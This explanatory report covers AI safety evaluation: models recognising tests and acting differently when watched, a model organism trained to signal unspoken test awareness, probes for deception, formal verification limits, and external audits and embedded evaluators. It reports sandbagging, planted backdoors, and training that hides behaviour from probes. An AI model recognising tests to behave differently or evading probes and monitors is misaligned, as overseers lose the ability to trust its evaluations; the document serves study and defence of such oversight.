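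Within weeks, the problem led Anthropic to decide against publishing full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and false accusations of financial crime. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the company explained that the model had often recognised the tests, and that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real behaviour.

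### Recognition that leaves no trace in the text

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This works only if a model writes down what it has noticed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute asked two models afterwards whether an interaction had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly identified 12.5% of the tests, and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, so counting only those remarks would have suggested that the newer model was less aware.

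*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a strong internal representation of being tested did not necessarily predict whether a model would say it was being tested. Even a model that rarely said so could have a strong representation. Developers therefore need a way to detect this recognition directly from the model's activations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, reports that the model mentioned testing in about 6% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, substantially more often than earlier models did. Anthropic also ran three probes on the model's activations, and separately asked the model how likely each transcript was to come from a test. It then compared several kinds of test with real coding sessions by its own staff.

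The probes and the model's own ratings both easily separated real sessions from tests in which another AI model had invented everything, including the results of the tested model's actions. Their results differed on more realistic tests. The probes could not distinguish real sessions from tests that Anthropic had adapted from them. The ratings did somewhat better on those tests but failed on invented tasks that ran in a real coding environment.

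It is unclear which measure is accurate, because a probe may respond to an unrelated concept, and a question asked afterwards may prompt reasoning that the model didn't do during the test. Anthropic reports that awareness of being tested has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. It also concludes that basing tests on real sessions makes them more realistic, though the most dangerous situations may have no real sessions to copy.

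To judge a detector properly, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to signal this with a section sign (§). They used about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign to their answers whenever they believe someone is testing them. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning.

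The sign mostly behaved as intended. On one set of exam-style questions, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers. On a set of harmful requests, it added the sign to 5.0% of answers by default and to 94.3% when its instructions described the conversation as an evaluation. When the instructions stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every set in the comparison.

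Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the activations, before the model had written it. Besides probes and activation oracles, they used the Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into words by approximating the effect of the later layers. They scored each method by its AUC. This is the chance that the method gives a higher score to a random case in which the model went on to add the sign than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The best version of each method, applied just before the model began its reasoning, achieved these scores:

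| | Best linear probe | Best Jacobian Lens reading | Best activation oracle question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench, a set designed to study evaluation awareness | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers, another such set | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

These scores are weak, even though each is the best of many attempts. The puzzle scores are also misleading, because every prompt in that set began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97. A probe could therefore have done well by detecting the word. Donnelly and colleagues also tried four directions made from contrasting prompts, which is how Anthropic builds its probes. One of the four came from an Anthropic system card. Overall, these directions did no better than guessing.

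Anthropic's measurements may still be useful. Donnelly and colleagues built their tools on the original Qwen model and then applied them to the retrained one, which may have made the task harder. Their model also responded mainly to exam-like questions, not to requests that seemed designed to trap it, which are Anthropic's main concern. In other ways the experiment was easy, because the cues were obvious and the researchers had a correct answer for every case, which nobody has for a commercial model.

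Steering worked better than detection. One direction from earlier research predicted the sign in real user conversations no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.48. Yet steering towards it raised the share of answers with the sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering away cut the share to 0.9%. The suppression experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be more trustworthy than a probe meant to identify individual moments of recognition. They measure how the model behaves on average when researchers weaken the idea of being tested, which doesn't require knowing when that idea was active in the model.

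### Can interpretability find deception reliably?

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's internals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented it as a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. The argument for this view is that internals are harder to fake than behaviour. A capable, deceptive model could tell its testers whatever they wanted to hear, so its behaviour would look the same as an honest model's. Faking its activations seems much harder, because the model has to use them to work out the deception.

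Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, held this view but argued against it later the same year. He agreed that behaviour is weak evidence but thought people were excusing the same weakness in interpretability. Current tools miss some features and misdescribe others. Researchers have no known correct account of what a model is computing to check their findings against, so they struggle to tell whether they are making progress. Much of a model may consist of rules of thumb that no neat explanation covers. An advanced model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools could not follow them.

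Nanda also thought it would be extremely hard to prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception. An investigator can learn a great deal by finding such a mechanism, but may miss it by looking in the wrong place. He still recommended using interpretability as one imperfect defence among several. For example, probes that need little compute could pass suspicious cases to a slower check.

The evidence since then supports Nanda on reliability. Black-box tools beat white-box ones in *AuditBench*. The sandbagging team could not tell its correct alarm from the false ones. The tools Donnelly and colleagues tested did little better than chance on one of four sets of prompts, even though the model had been trained to reveal the answer in its output. None of these results comes close to the standard Nanda had in mind, something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

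Amodei's argument also has some support. The probes flagged Cedar when its transcripts looked innocent, as one would expect if activations are harder to fake than words. Steering showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score depended partly on its recognising the test. Both findings concern deception or something close to it, and they make a good case for inspecting a model's internals before its release, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof of honesty.

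The way companies train commercial models may also support Amodei's view. Companies work hard to make a model's answers sound friendly and honest, so a commercial model's answers may reveal less than a research model's. If companies do not train on the activations in the same way, the activations may remain informative even when the answers no longer are. The *AuditBench* comparison would then understate the value of white-box tools, because its models had received only modest training in concealment.

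This advantage lasts only while developers don't train the model to change what probes read in its activations. If a company trained a model until a deception probe stopped flagging it, the model might have become honest, or it might have learned to deceive in a way the probe misses. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which training hid behaviour from such tools, and their rules barred the red team from training this way. An inspector who relies on a probe therefore needs to know whether the developer has ever trained against it, and may not be able to tell from the weights alone.

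## Can a model's safety be proved from its weights?

When an investigator finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may be safe, or the investigator may have missed something. A single harmful answer proves that a model can produce one, but proving that it never will requires ruling out every input, including those nobody has thought of. Formal verification aims to do this by proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification.

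Let *f* be a network, *X* the set of inputs it might receive and *S* the set of safe outputs. The usual form of the guarantee is:

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *S*.

The proof does not cover inputs outside *X*, or dangers that whoever wrote *S* overlooked.

### A proof for three neurons

Suppose a tiny network controls a drip that delivers a drug. Its input, *x*, is a sensor reading between 0 and 1, and its output, *c*, is a dose in millilitres. Doses of up to 3 ml are safe. The network has three neurons, each of which replaces a negative total with zero:

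*a* = max(0, 2*x*)

*b* = max(0, *x*)

*c* = max(0, *a* − *b*).

Interval bounds cover every possible reading, whereas testing a thousand would leave infinitely many untested. They do this by working out the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have. Here *a* lies between 0 and 2, and *b* between 0 and 1. The total *a* − *b* therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, which puts *c* between 0 and 2. Since 2 is less than 3, the dose is safe for every reading. This is a complete proof, and anyone with the weights can check it.

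The bound is looser than it needs to be because it allows for *a* being 2 while *b* is 0, which can't happen since *b* is always half of *a*. The true dose is 2*x* − *x* = *x*, which never exceeds 1 ml. If a second copy of the three neurons takes *c* as its input, the true output is still *x*, but the calculation starts from a range of 0 to 2 and ends with a range of 0 to 4. The proof then fails, even though the network is as safe as before. Each further copy doubles the bound, which reaches 1,024 ml with ten copies.

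One remedy is to divide *X* into pieces and check each separately. Splitting the readings at 0.5 lowers the six-neuron network's bound from 4 ml to 3 ml, which is just enough. But a network with 100 inputs, each divided in two, would have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to check, or more than 10³⁰. Better methods keep track of relationships such as *b* being half of *a*, but they require more computation. Researchers compare their verification tools at an annual contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems.

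### More inputs than anyone can check

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible inputs that are 1,000 tokens long, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Interval bounds avoid checking inputs one at a time, but over the many layers of a large model they would usually become too loose to rule anything out.

Even a single prompt is difficult, because a model normally picks each token at random from a list of probabilities and can give many different answers. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a program that calculates firm limits on how likely an acceptable answer is. It builds a tree of possible answers and always works next on the most probable unresolved one. A separate checker labels each finished answer as acceptable or unacceptable. If *A* is the total probability of the answers found acceptable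 so far, and *U* the total probability of those still unresolved, the true probability *P* of an acceptable answer satisfies

*A* ≤ *P* ≤ *A* + *U*.

Suppose the program has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 70% and unacceptable ones with a total of 10%. The other 20% is unresolved, so *P* must be between 70% and 90%. Unlike an estimate from a random sample, these limits can't be wrong by chance.

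Wadhwa and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights, checking for leaked private information, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based method did. This is a real advance for models of that size, but it still finds faults rather than proving a model safe. Each proof also covers only one prompt. To cover more, the researchers sampled from a range of hostile instructions wrapped around the same requests, which gave a statistical result. For every model and task, at least 42% of those instructions were risky, with 95% confidence.

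*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a minimum for the chance that a model gives a harmful answer. The method compares a model's harmful and harmless answers to find a direction in its activations, as in steering, and uses that direction to guide a search for more harmful answers. It then adds up the probabilities that the unaltered model assigns to the harmful answers found. Such directions are unreliable, but a poor one would only make the search less productive, and the total would still be a valid minimum. However, Wadhwa and colleagues point out that a minimum can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

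### Nobody can write down "harmful"

The other obstacle is defining the set *S*. BEAVER's checker can be a search for forbidden words, a program that analyses code, or another AI model. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees are relative to the checker the user chooses. If the checker misses veiled threats, a model proved to always satisfy it could still produce them.

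A longer list of forbidden outputs would not solve this, because any set *S* either includes the email to the accountant or excludes it, regardless of whether her manager or a criminal sends it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from its internals. The developer could also use an easier measure, such as the number of complaints. That might track harm well until someone trained a model to minimise complaints, since the model might learn to discourage people from complaining.

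### What Rice's theorem rules out

People who doubt that anyone can verify AI often cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has one of these properties. If "safe" is such a property, no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones.

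But Rice's theorem covers programs that can accept inputs of any length and may run forever. A fixed network that reads at most 1,000 tokens and writes at most 1,000 always stops and has a finite number of possible inputs and outputs, so someone with unlimited time could check them all. The difficulty is the amount of computation this takes, though a particular network may have a proof that needs much less, as the three neurons did.

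In the discussion of Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that engineers don't need to verify software in general, because they can design their own systems to be verifiable. This works for programs that people write, but it helps less with a language model, since ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, whether or not anyone can prove anything about the result.

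Even when the model is finite, the specification can make verification undecidable. Suppose *S* contains only secure computer programs, and the model's job is to write code. There is no general procedure for deciding whether that code is secure, so a verifier would have to use a narrower test, such as checking for known security flaws.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and his 16 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want guarantees about how an AI system's outputs affect the world. Their approach has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

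For a self-driving car, the world model might describe the road, the weather and how other drivers behave, along with the uncertainty in each. The specification would include traffic rules and a limit on the risk of a collision. Monitors in the car would check whether the world model's assumptions still held. If the world model covered only dry roads and it began to snow, the car would switch to a simpler backup system with a more limited guarantee.

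Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Improvised testing is at level 1, and automated attacks that use a model's internal states are at level 5. A proven upper limit on the probability of failure is at level 9, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need at least level 8.

They also give a formula for what happens when the world model might be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most *ε* at each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

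(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of error at each step, its chance of making no errors is about 99% over ten steps but only 37% over 1,000. A guarantee may therefore be much more useful if it covers a short period and someone renews it.

Guaranteed safe AI does not require anyone to understand the weights, because the verifier can check each action that the AI proposes. In that form, it is closer to the policy engine outside an agent than to a proof about a model.

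### Proofs and the physical world

Dickson mainly objects that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. Engineers for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used formal verification to prove that the landing computer's design contained no errors of the kinds they specified, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely or that no transistor would fail. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

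Living things are much harder to model than a landing computer. One proposed use of guaranteed safe AI is a DNA-making machine that provably refuses dangerous sequences. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter on the essay adds that software has the same problem, because a program might send ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule this out, a proof would have to describe every system the program might reach.

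*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the approach, argues that a world model can be incomplete without being wrong. Engineers may be able to prove that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Similarly, a verifier could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body. It could check whether any of the virus's proteins would let it enter a human cell, and reject the virus if the answer was unclear. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, but that may be acceptable.

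A critic who commented on the reply called it "risible" to claim that such cautious models can be both correct and useful. This objection has some force, because biologists would need to know every route by which a virus can enter a cell, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that their knowledge falls far short of what such proofs require. The critic also thought that monitoring a system would be pointless if its safety had really been guaranteed. That complaint is unfair, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring is how an operator would learn that the world model had failed.

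The supporters concede that their approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. They recommend it for well-understood systems, such as electrical grids, and for writing software without exploitable bugs. Those uses could do a lot of good. For example, a weapons-capable model would be less dangerous if the software guarding its weights had no flaws. But proving that software correct would not prove that the model itself is safe.

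Most of the progress the supporters describe is in writing proofs. They report that AI systems' success rate on one set of formal mathematics problems rose from 26% to 63% within a year. Faster proving will help with verified software, where the specification is often clear. It does much less to answer Dickson's objection, which is mainly about the world model and the specification. Since 2025, BEAVER has shown that proofs about large language models are possible, but its checkers evaluate text and do not model what happens after someone reads it.

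### Turning understanding into proof

A proof can be much shorter if the person writing it understands how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They wanted a guarantee about a network's accuracy over all its possible inputs, whereas most earlier verification had covered only inputs close to one example, such as slightly altered versions of a single picture.

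Their transformers were tiny. Each had one layer and had to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers trained 151 of them, which were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers found that the transformers gave more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copied the number that received the most attention.

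There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could also check every one and compare the result with shorter proofs:

| Method of proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's basic structure to reduce the number of cases | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the detailed explanation of how it finds the largest number | 2 million | 70.2% |

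The method in the second row relies on a mathematical property of these networks. For example, a network must be right on the input 5, 60, 12, 33 if it is right on every input that keeps the 60 and the final 33 but uses only one of the other two numbers, such as 5, 60, 5, 33. The researchers could therefore skip most inputs with four different numbers.

The guarantees in the last row are weaker because the explanation is incomplete. Some of the weights look like noise, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The same problem made the bound on the drug dose double with every copy of the network. In some of the short proofs, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 0.0003%, although the networks were almost always right. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why this apparent noise cancels out in practice. They suggest that researchers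 may have to accept estimates of typical behaviour instead of guarantees about the worst case.

A guarantee of average accuracy would also be too weak for many safety questions. A network that is right on at least 95.31% of inputs could still be wrong on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million, and a single input might be enough to trigger a hidden behaviour. The same method could in principle prove other properties, but someone would first have to specify them formally.

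Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks that learned to combine rearrangements of four or five objects. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) covers networks that do arithmetic as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. It explains a type of layer that Gross and colleagues' networks lacked and that earlier researchers had not fully explained. This is useful because real language models contain such layers, but the tasks in both papers are still far simpler than writing a paragraph.

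For now, the method may be more useful for testing explanations, which interpretability researchers otherwise struggle to check. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to measure how accurate and simple an explanation is, because a better explanation should yield a shorter proof or a tighter guarantee. The researchers who studied rearrangements used this test to argue that earlier explanations of the same networks were incomplete.

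Another option is to replace the network with ordinary code that can be proved correct. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a network that learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's method and rewrote it as code, and the researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Nobody has yet rewritten a whole large language model in this way.

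### Can anyone claim that a mechanism is absent?

Cryptographers have shown that someone who controls a model's training can sabotage at least some kinds of network by planting behaviour that no efficient inspection will find. The result assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe and that the inspector has limited computing power. The strongest version, in which the inspector has the weights, covers only some simple kinds of model. The result does not show that accidental faults are equally well hidden, or that nobody can build a network in a way that rules out such sabotage.

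In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask whether anyone can credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. They think interpretability is necessary to support such a claim, because alignment depends on what a model is trying to achieve as well as on how it behaves. This seems right for a model that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

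But they also describe a field that cannot yet support such a claim. Many studies use small models and simple tasks, and often examine the prediction of a single token, while real answers contain hundreds. Researchers too rarely compare their methods with simpler alternatives. On one set of tests for steering language models, prompting and fine-tuning often worked better than methods based on interpretability.

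To claim that a model has no mechanism for deception, a developer would have to account for the parts of the network that nobody has explained. In Gross and colleagues' one-layer networks, the unexplained parts reduced a guarantee from nearly 100% to almost nothing, and researchers have explained a much smaller share of any commercial model.

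## What can outside auditors and regulators certify?

An outside auditor can report how a model did on a set of tests, confirm that customers are getting the tested model, check whether the company follows its own procedures, and establish who has accepted responsibility for harm. These claims need different evidence, and a company can pass on one while failing on another. No outsider can certify that a commercial model has no mechanism for deception, because developers cannot show this.

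### What a clean test result supports

Suppose an auditor sends a model 3,000 requests for help with making a nerve agent, and the model refuses them all. It may still fail occasionally. If it fails on a share *p* of such requests, and the requests are independent, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor works out how large *p* would have to be for a clean run to have only a 5% chance:

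(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This means that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a clean run of this length would happen no more than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance the model is safe.

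A failure rate just below 1 in 1,000 could still mean almost 1,000 harmful answers in every million such requests. To support a rate below one in a million, the auditor would need 3 million clean trials, which is feasible for short questions but not for tasks that take an agent hours. If even one of the 3,000 trials failed, the auditor could only support a rate below about 1 in 630.

The trials also have to be independent. If the auditor wrote 30 prompts and sent each one 100 times, the model might respond to every copy of a prompt the same way. In the worst case, the test has only 30 independent trials, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10. Grading errors matter too. If an AI grader misses half of the harmful answers, the true failure rate could be as high as 1 in 500.

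A developer could also run the test repeatedly and show the auditor only the best run. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has about a 5% chance of completing a 3,000-request test without a failure. Over 20 runs, the chance of at least one run without a failure is 64%. The auditor therefore needs a record of every run, which access to the model cannot provide.

Even a well-run test covers only requests similar to those it includes. An auditor who tests only in English learns little about requests in Welsh. Criminals also don't pick requests at random, because they can keep rewording one until it works. For that risk, an auditor can report how many hours skilled testers spent attacking the safeguard and what they found. If the model recognises when it is being tested, as some commercial models do, passing may show only how it behaves during tests.

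### From the tested model to the company

An auditor can identify a model by computing a hash of its weights, which is a short string that a standard formula produces from a file. Changing even one weight almost certainly changes the string. For an open-weight model, anyone can check that the released file has the same hash as the tested one. If the weights stay on the company's servers, the auditor has to compute the hash there, with software that the company could have altered to return the expected hash. Sending the same prompts to the tested and deployed models would reveal a large change, but might miss one that affects only a few inputs.

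A matching hash also does not verify the filters and instructions around the model. These can matter a great deal, as OpenAI found when it repeated its tests after the Hugging Face attack, so a certificate should list them as well as the weights.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want those findings to expire automatically when the conditions change. Auditors would periodically assess things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Between reviews, automated checks would monitor the model's behaviour and settings for changes.

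Auditors are more used to checking whether a company follows its procedures. Suppose a company promises to investigate every severe security alert within 30 minutes. An auditor could pick 60 of the year's alerts at random and read the records. If staff had handled all 60 properly, the auditor could conclude with about 95% confidence, using the rule of three, that less than 5% of the recorded alerts were mishandled. But the auditor can sample only recorded alerts. If one team had switched off its alerts in March, the auditor wouldn't learn that from the list, though an employee might mention it in an interview.

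A company can also follow a bad procedure perfectly. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask auditors both to verify the company's claims and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

Auditors can check documents that help establish who is responsible for harm. They can confirm that a named executive approved a release, or that an insurance policy covers harm caused by the company's AI, but only a court can decide who has to pay a particular victim. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to insist on explicit coverage when buying from leading AI companies. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a good reason to demand a thorough audit.

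### How much an auditor has to take on trust

Two audits can reach the same verdict with very different evidence behind it. One auditor may have read what the company chose to send, while another searched its records for anything the company had left out. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell readers how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company:

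| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
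| AAL-3 | The same broad questions, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Auditors examine companies because many of the risks they want to cover don't come from a model's answers. They want to cover misuse and unintended behaviour, but also the theft of a model or users' data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A perfect score on a refusal test would not show whether a thief could copy the weights. To find that out, the auditor has to look at who can open the files, how the company screens its staff, and what managers do when the security team asks for more time.

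Brundage and colleagues call the top two levels infeasible for both technical and organisational reasons. For example, suppose a company audited at AAL-4 declares five models and shows the auditor how much computing power each one used. To rule out a secret sixth model, the auditor would need a reliable count of the company's chips, including rented ones, and a record of what each chip had been doing. The auditor's own software would have to run on machines that the company could not tamper with. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and trial audits to make this possible at a reasonable cost. They also think the world needs many more qualified auditors.

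Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports illustrate current practice. For a 2025 review, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed Anthropic's claims about whether AI was speeding up its own research. Anthropic's report drew on evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey, that the company only summarised in public. METR saw some of this evidence but did not consider whether Anthropic should have published it. Reviews like these can catch bad reasoning and overconfident claims, but they would be much less effective against a company that had prepared its documents to mislead.

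### The case for letting auditors inside the model

Casper and colleagues think auditors need white-box access because it lets them look for failures much more effectively. Suppose an auditor is looking for a 20-token prompt that gets past the refusals of a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. There are 2 million ways to change a single token in the prompt. With black-box access, the auditor would have to try each change to see its effect. White-box access lets the auditor use gradients to roughly estimate the effects of all 2 million changes in one calculation, then test the most promising few. If this search finds no prompt that works, that is stronger evidence that the refusals are robust than a few thousand failed guesses would be.

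Auditors can also gather evidence by fine-tuning a copy of the model. If the copy soon produces instructions for making a pathogen, a thief with the weights could probably get them the same way. An auditor who can only ask questions cannot tell whether the model lacks information or is withholding it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and contributed to the paper by Casper and colleagues, also argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to the internals, to provide good assurance about models that recognise tests (Apollo Research, 2026). Deeper access would help Apollo's own business, but the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 support its conclusion.

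However, *AuditBench* showed that access to a model's internals does not guarantee that auditors will find more. The case for white-box access therefore currently rests more on letting auditors fine-tune the model and search with gradients than on letting them interpret its internals.

Developers object that deeper access endangers their secrets, because each additional person who can reach a model's weights increases the risk of theft. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) look for safeguards that would protect both the evaluators and the developer's data during remote evaluations. Casper and colleagues' controlled interface addresses the worst case, because the auditor never holds a copy of the weights. A developer could also keep the work on its own premises and limit how many activations or gradients an auditor can take away.

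Auditors may also need to keep their test questions hidden from the developer, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If an auditor runs 500 questions about pathogens on the company's servers, the company could record them and train its next model to refuse those exact questions. The model would then pass the same test a year later without being any safer.

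Apollo Research suggests that an independent party could review sensitive internals and report only its conclusion to the public. Financial auditors work in much the same way. But the public then can't check the evidence, so it has to rely on the auditor's skill and independence.

### Evidence that an auditor can misuse

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested what happens when an auditor has to write a report using evidence from inside a model. In this small workshop study, the auditor was itself an AI model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It wrote reports on 60 passages from laws and other documents about AI governance. For each passage, it had to identify the issues, point to the relevant words and cite the evidence that supported its findings.

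Yoo varied the evidence in ten ways, which produced 600 reports. In one version, the auditor received ordinary notes on the passage, such as key phrases and possible issues. In another, it received internal evidence, which Yoo had obtained by applying interpretability tools to a second small model, Gemma 2 2B. Human reviewers wrote their own summaries of the passages, then used them to score 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. The average scores for three of the versions were:

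| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

With internal evidence alone, the reports were almost as correct as before but much less closely tied to the words of the passage. Adding the ordinary notes back fixed this and made the reports slightly more useful than they were with the notes alone. But the combined evidence contained about seven times as many items as the notes, so the improvement may have come from having more material.

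Yoo then gave the auditor internal evidence from a different passage. The auditor cited it almost as often as the right evidence, 9.65 times per report compared with 10.13. Of these 60 reports, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The auditor had apparently understood the passage by reading it and then added irrelevant citations to its findings. Only three of the 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak.

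The lower grounding scores are weak evidence about audits of models. A small model's activations are an odd source of evidence about what a law means, so it isn't surprising that they distracted the auditor. An auditor looking for weapons knowledge, by contrast, would be examining the internals to learn about the model itself. Both models were also very small by current standards.

The mismatched evidence is more worrying, because the same mistake could happen in any audit that produces a long list of readable labels. A report might cite a feature labelled "deception" that came from the wrong model and still reach the right conclusion for other reasons, so checking the conclusion would not expose the mistake. A second reviewer would have to trace each citation back to the model and the input that produced it. Companies that use AI auditors could also plant irrelevant evidence, as Yoo did,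 to see whether the auditor notices.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator has access close to an employee's, and so can in principle know the company as an insider does while remaining free to criticise it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but not replace them, partly because internal teams know their own systems so well. Embedded evaluators could acquire some of that knowledge.

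Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can otherwise talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks.

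The gap around architecture could matter if, for example, a design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make monitors that read the written reasoning less useful. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share the information after an internal check when there is a strong enough reason. METR's team is also separated from its METR colleagues, and even those who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing.

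METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. METR can then tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

METR is the only organisation so far in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.

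Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority with legal powers over the bank. METR can describe a problem in public, but it cannot order Anthropic to fix it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements covering four organisations:

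| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
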